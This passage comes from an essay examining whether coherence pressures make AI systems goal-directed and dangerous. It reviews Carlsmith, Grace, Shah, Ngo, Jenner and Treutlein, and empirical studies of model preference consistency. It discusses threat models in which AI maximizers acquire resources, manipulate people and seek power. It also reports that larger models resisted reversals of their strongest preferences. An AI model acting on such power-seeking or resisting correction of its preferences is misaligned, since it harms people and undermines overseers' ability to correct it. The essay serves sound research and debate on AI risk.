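This is a good objection to talk of utility, but the incoherent agent can still be criticized. Carlsmith says that a man who stabs a pencil into his own eye on a dare has messed up, even if his preferences about lizards are intransitive. One can also tell the diner, without mentioning utility, that she prefers having the cent to not having it, but that only returns the argument to the stalemate between the cent and the swaps. In a follow-up essay, *Seeing more whole* (2023), Carlsmith allows that some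 version of the money-pump story may still have a role.

### Apples, oranges, pears and grapes

Carlsmith thinks there are strong arguments for transitivity that have nothing to do with losing money. Suppose an agent prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. Someone offers it a choice between two lotteries. Lottery I gives an even chance of apples or pears, and lottery II gives an even chance of oranges or grapes. If a coin decides the outcome, there are two ways to set up lottery II:

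| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| I | apples | pears |
| II | oranges | grapes |
| II, with the sides swapped | grapes | oranges |

Whichever way the coin lands, the agent prefers what lottery I gives to what lottery II gives. But if someone swaps the sides, the agent prefers what lottery II gives, again in either case. Swapping the sides doesn't change the chance of getting each fruit. So if the agent cares only about those chances, it must think that each lottery is better than the other, and it can't choose both. This is an outright contradiction of the kind that Carlsmith thinks nobody can live with, and the agent reaches it without trading anything or losing money.

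The principle Carlsmith originally used to reach this result was too strong, and he later added a note saying that he had formulated it wrongly. It ranks one lottery above another if, for every outcome of the second, the first offers at least as great a chance of something better. By that rule, an even chance of $110 or nothing ranks above an even chance of $90 or $100, because the rule counts the same $110 twice, once against the $90 and once against the $100. The fruit example doesn't rely on this double counting, because the table matches each fruit in one lottery with a different fruit in the other.

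The agent could still escape the argument by saying that it matters whether the oranges come with heads or with tails, or by denying that an option is better when it turns out better whatever happens. Both are strange things to say, and Carlsmith expects intransitive agents to say many such things once they apply their preferences to decisions in general. This problem is harder to dismiss than a money pump, because an agent can't solve it by ceasing to care about money. But an agent that doesn't mind saying strange things doesn't have to change its preferences, and Carlsmith imagines it shrugging and picking whichever lottery it feels like.

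### Reasons and predictions

In a footnote, Carlsmith connects this to the debate about AI. People who predict that a system will make itself coherent often reason that coherence is free power and that the system will want free power. That prediction is weaker if becoming coherent would require the system to give up things it cares about, because it may then decide against the change.

Carlsmith guesses that the strongest reasons to expect coherent AI are forces outside the system, such as training and commercial incentives. He notes that these arguments may weaken too if they also assume that coherence adds power without any sacrifice. They probably weaken less, because designers act on their own preferences and only have to weigh the cost of retraining against what they gain.

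## From coherence to goal-directed AI

Suppose that training, competition or self-reform does make an AI system coherent. It then has a utility function, but people who worry about AI want to know whether it will be goal-directed, meaning that it reliably acts to bring about certain outcomes across many situations, for instance by gathering resources and getting around obstacles. Rohin Shah argues that coherence doesn't imply this, because even a system that does nothing but twitch can have a utility function.

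### The twitching robot

Grace sets out Shah's objection at the start of her March 2021 essay. Take a robot that twitches on the floor. Let *h* be the entire history of the world up to some moment, let *a* be an action the robot could take next, and define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the robot in fact does } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The robot scores 1 at every moment, and no other behaviour could score more, so it maximizes expected utility. Everything else does too, because anyone can write a function like this for any behaviour.

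The pizza diner's preferences are over kinds of slice, and no utility function fits them. She can also return to a kind of slice she had before, whereas the robot's utility function is over whole histories, which never repeat. The theory of rational choice doesn't settle whether an agent has to care about things like kinds of slice or about whole histories. Grace mentions a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline could describe this as money-pumping her, but she wanted to visit Paris and come back.

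If every behaviour maximizes some utility function, knowing that a future AI system will maximize one doesn't rule out anything it might do. Much behaviour is harmless, so coherence alone can't make a machine dangerous.

### Looking coherent and being coherent

The first of Grace's two answers is that Shah's argument is about logical implication, whereas predicting AI requires probabilities. The robot example shows that coherence doesn't rule out twitching, but coherence could still make twitching much less likely. In a comment on Grace's essay, Rob Bensinger said he thought the word "imply" in Shah's title had misled people. In ordinary speech it often means "makes likely", but Shah used it in the mathematical sense.

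Shah could respond that if everything already counts as coherent, coherence can't favour some systems over others, even probabilistically. Grace's other answer addresses this objection. She thinks coherence depends on an agent's preferences and beliefs as well as its behaviour. An onlooker who invents a utility function for the robot hasn't shown that the robot has it. If the robot twitches because it has two conflicting urges, it is incoherent regardless of how its twitches look, and it may change if it can notice the conflict, cares about it and can correct it.

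Assistant-Bot, the program that ended up paying $6 a week for a gym membership no better than the $5 one, could be coherent too. It might like agreeing to things or talking to the gym's sales program. If either were true, it would have nothing to correct. (Grace also suggests that it might like prices whose prime factors have a larger sum, but then it would have refused the discount from $7 to $6, because 7 is prime and the prime factors of 6 add up to 5.) But if it just wants its user to have a good membership and more money, the same purchases come from a conflict that needs fixing.

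Grace uses an example of two parked cars to show that such conflicts can be real even when nobody can see them. The couple in one car is happy to sit there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are stationary, but the second is more likely to drive off eventually.

She then guesses that an agent that has removed its conflicts will probably resemble its old self. If a creature is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a wish to ride a dolphin. It will also waste less. A company that cycles through three chief executives with different policies puts much of its effort into undoing its own work. So reform should usually leave an agent pursuing something like its old aims more effectively, and rarely produce a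 twitching robot. Grace offers these as plausible hypotheses and concludes that coherence pushes "at least weakly toward risk".

Much depends on what AI systems care about at the start. Grace expects those with anything like preferences to begin by caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks. That is reasonable, since people will build them to do jobs, but it means the goals come from the builders and coherence only makes those goals more consistent.

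### Where the goals come from

Shah replied that Grace had mistaken his target. He accepted that an agent does best by maximizing expected utility if it cares about things and those things are fairly simple. He was attacking an argument he used to hear often, which doesn't assume that the agent cares about such things. The argument is that a superintelligent system will follow the principles of rationality and so satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that one can therefore model it as maximizing expected utility, and that it will then seek power and kill everyone. The twitching robot is a counterexample to the last step. Shah thought a superintelligent expert system might not care about anything, and he found it questionable whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, did.

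Grace then suggested splitting the argument into two steps. She had taken coherence arguments to be about how a system that weakly has goals comes to pursue outcomes consistently and effectively, which she called strongly having goals. Shah was objecting to an earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals. He agreed that this was basically right and that the step from weakly to strongly having goals made sense, though he didn't know how strong the effect was. Neither expected any pressure on a system with no goals. Grace thought it was unclear whether the pressure becomes substantial as soon as a system has any goals or stays weak until the system is nearly a maximizer.

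By the end they hardly disagreed. Shah even thought a superintelligent system probably would care about things, though he found this much less obvious than other people did. He wanted them to argue for it from facts about how people build AI instead of presenting it as a consequence of a theorem. But he granted the step from weak goals to strong ones, which Grace questioned three months later. If she is right to doubt it, the pressure might have to come from a system's makers or its competitors.

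Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had a more basic complaint about that step. He says he doesn't know what it means, and doubts that anyone does, because nobody has explained what it is for a real system to be a coherent maximizer. Grace's argument needs preferences that exist inside an agent separately from its behaviour. But her footnote on what might count as such a preference refers to a tendency to produce actions that favour certain outcomes. This describes preferences in terms of behaviour again, so Shah's objection still applies.

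Ngo compares utility to health points, the number that tells a player how close a game character is to dying. One could prove theorems about health points in some class of games, such as that having more is always good. Real people can also take too much damage and die, so something like health points must apply to them, but the theorems may not. Ngo thinks "maximizes expected utility" is likewise clearly related to something important about real agents, but that using it in place of "goal-directed" hides how little anyone understands the relation.

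Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, liked the analogy but drew the opposite lesson. He imagined someone showing that doctors deciding whom to treat first would do best by giving each patient a number of health points, and that similar injuries reduce everyone's points by similar amounts. He thought this would be a big advance, even if nobody had defined "damage". Ngo agreed that it could help with triage, but he worried about doctors who went on to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible, because the concept doesn't describe cells or metabolic pathways.

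Ngo seems right about what is missing. The example of the parked cars is persuasive because everyone already knows that people have wishes and can disagree. In a machine, someone would first have to find the parts that correspond to the two partners. But Kokotajlo's point also holds, and a rough concept might be enough to predict that a system that keeps undoing its own work will get less done.

### Pseudo-agents

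In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) lists what she sees as gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would be catastrophic. That argument begins with the claim that such systems will probably be goal-directed. People give three reasons: goal-directed systems are useful, training may produce them by accident, and coherence arguments may imply that weakly goal-directed systems will become more so. Grace points out that these may not all be reasons to expect the same kind of goal-directedness.

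Utility maximization is the kind of goal-directedness that clearly leads to conflict. A maximizer has a reason to control anything that helps it get what it wants, and that could be everything. Grace imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. They could agree to make everything into red cubes, but if each project might fail for lack of energy, they are probably rivals.

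Grace uses the term "pseudo-agent" for a machine that pushes toward particular goals without maximizing a utility function. Real maximization would take more computation than any physical thing can do, so people are pseudo-agents at best. A thermostat is at one end of the range of pseudo-agents. A better thermostat might also open and close the windows. A system far along the range keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire.

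Grace thinks there may be many useful systems near the thermostat's end. Her example is a robot that tidies a house using a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". For every position of its body, a rule specifies how each part should move. The robot could reliably tidy the house, but it wouldn't look for new ways to do so, and it might fail in an unfamiliar building. Grace sees no pressure on it to become more coherent unless some of its reflexes lead it to think about improving itself. It is hard to see how a money pump would bother the robot, since it has no view about its losses. It could waste energy carrying the same cup between two rooms, and its owner might then replace a rule.

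An AI system's owner might prefer that it not be a maximizer. People want goal-directed machines because they can hand over an objective and leave the planning to the machine. But if a maximizer with slightly wrong goals does great harm, it will probably also do many smaller things its owner dislikes. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She describes a possible future in which AI systems make films, direct traffic and run Walmart at a profit. These systems plan and forecast, but they don't manipulate everybody's brains with nanotechnology, because they behave like a person trying to make Walmart profitable rather than like a maximizer of its profits.

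Grace doesn't deny that there is a pressure toward coherence, but she says it has a finite strength that nobody has measured. How fast it would change a given system and how goal-directed a system must be before it causes a disaster are both empirical questions. Without answers to both, the existence of the pressure doesn't show that it will cause a disaster within any particular time.

### A repair that fails

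Even an agent that tries to reform might not become coherent. In Grace's example, an entity has these preferences, where ∼ means that it values two things equally:

$$\text{apples} \succ \text{bananas} \sim \text{oranges} \succ \text{pears} \succ \text{apples}$$

It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse. They are better when it compares the two directly. They are worse when it goes the long way round, since it prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, and values bananas and oranges equally. So it compromises, and values oranges and pears equally:

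$$\text{apples} \succ \text{bananas} \sim \text{oranges} \sim \text{pears} \succ \text{apples}$$

Grace calls the result exactly as incoherent as before. The preferences still form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them, but the cycle now contains two strict preferences instead of three. Suppose the entity will pay a cent for anything it strictly prefers and will swap for free between things it values equally. A trader could take three cents from it on each circuit before the repair but only two afterwards, so by that measure it is a little better off.

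It could go on compromising. If it next values pears and apples equally, it will lose one cent a circuit, and if it then values apples and bananas equally, it will lose nothing. It is then coherent, because it is indifferent between all four fruits, but it no longer pursues any of them. This supports Grace's larger point that an agent can become less incoherent at every step without ending up with a sensible utility function.

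A different repair, ranking pears above oranges, would have made the entity coherent immediately. It would then have preferred pears to apples, and apples to both bananas and oranges. Compromise works for the creature with the red balls because any single price makes it coherent, but fails here because the entity's conflict is about the order of the fruits. Grace guesses that failures like this are rarer than repairs that help, but says she doesn't know.

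### Objectives that nobody can yet achieve

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue for AI risk without mentioning utility maximization. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably ensures that some objective is achieved, however it works internally. They argue that people will build such systems because they want things done. If a system only gives advice and people carry it out, they treat the people and the system as a single system.

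The tidying robot is goal-directed on this definition, but they accept that it is safe. They also accept that a machine could drive a car from one place to another without being dangerous. They think the danger depends on how hard the objective is. A system that reliably achieves something all of humanity currently cannot must, more or less by definition, find a new way of doing it. They expect most of the new ways to include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. They also expect objectives to get harder, partly through competition. Once one political party has an AI system that places advertisements brilliantly, the other party needs one that can win an election against it.

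This is a good answer to the suggestion that reflexes might be enough, because nobody can write rules for curing a disease that nobody knows how to cure. But it is less clear that most new routes are dangerous. A proof of a theorem that no mathematician has been able to prove is a new route to a hard objective, and it need not involve acquiring or manipulating anything. Jenner and Treutlein admit that they rely on fuzzy intuitions to judge which objectives are hard enough to be catastrophic. They leave coherence out of their case, but say it could affect whether an AI system trained to accept correction would go on accepting it.

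### Measuring coherence in AI models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether 23 language models have coherent preferences, which they define as complete and transitive. This is close to the coherence that Grace discusses. Each model repeatedly chose between two of 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. In random sets of three outcomes, the largest models had cyclic preferences less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for coin flips. The researchers could also predict the models' utilities from their internal activity, which begins to supply what Ngo found missing.

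Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, whose team includes Anthropic researchers, measured something different. They usually took at least 30 answers to each question and divided a model's error into a consistent part (bias) and an inconsistent part (variance):

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0. On science questions, coding tasks and safety tests, models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini scored higher the longer they reasoned. Larger models in the Qwen3 family scored lower on easy questions and higher on the hardest ones, though the increase was less clear.

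The two results are compatible, since a model can rank outcomes consistently and still make erratic mistakes in physics. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as extremely coherent. One of the researchers agreed in the comments that the word had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion.

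Both teams compared models that developers had already trained, and neither observed a model reforming its own preferences. Mazeika and colleagues came closest when they asked models about futures in which some of their preferences had reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences. An agent may need to reverse a preference to become coherent, as the entity with the fruit did, but these models only answered questions about reversals.
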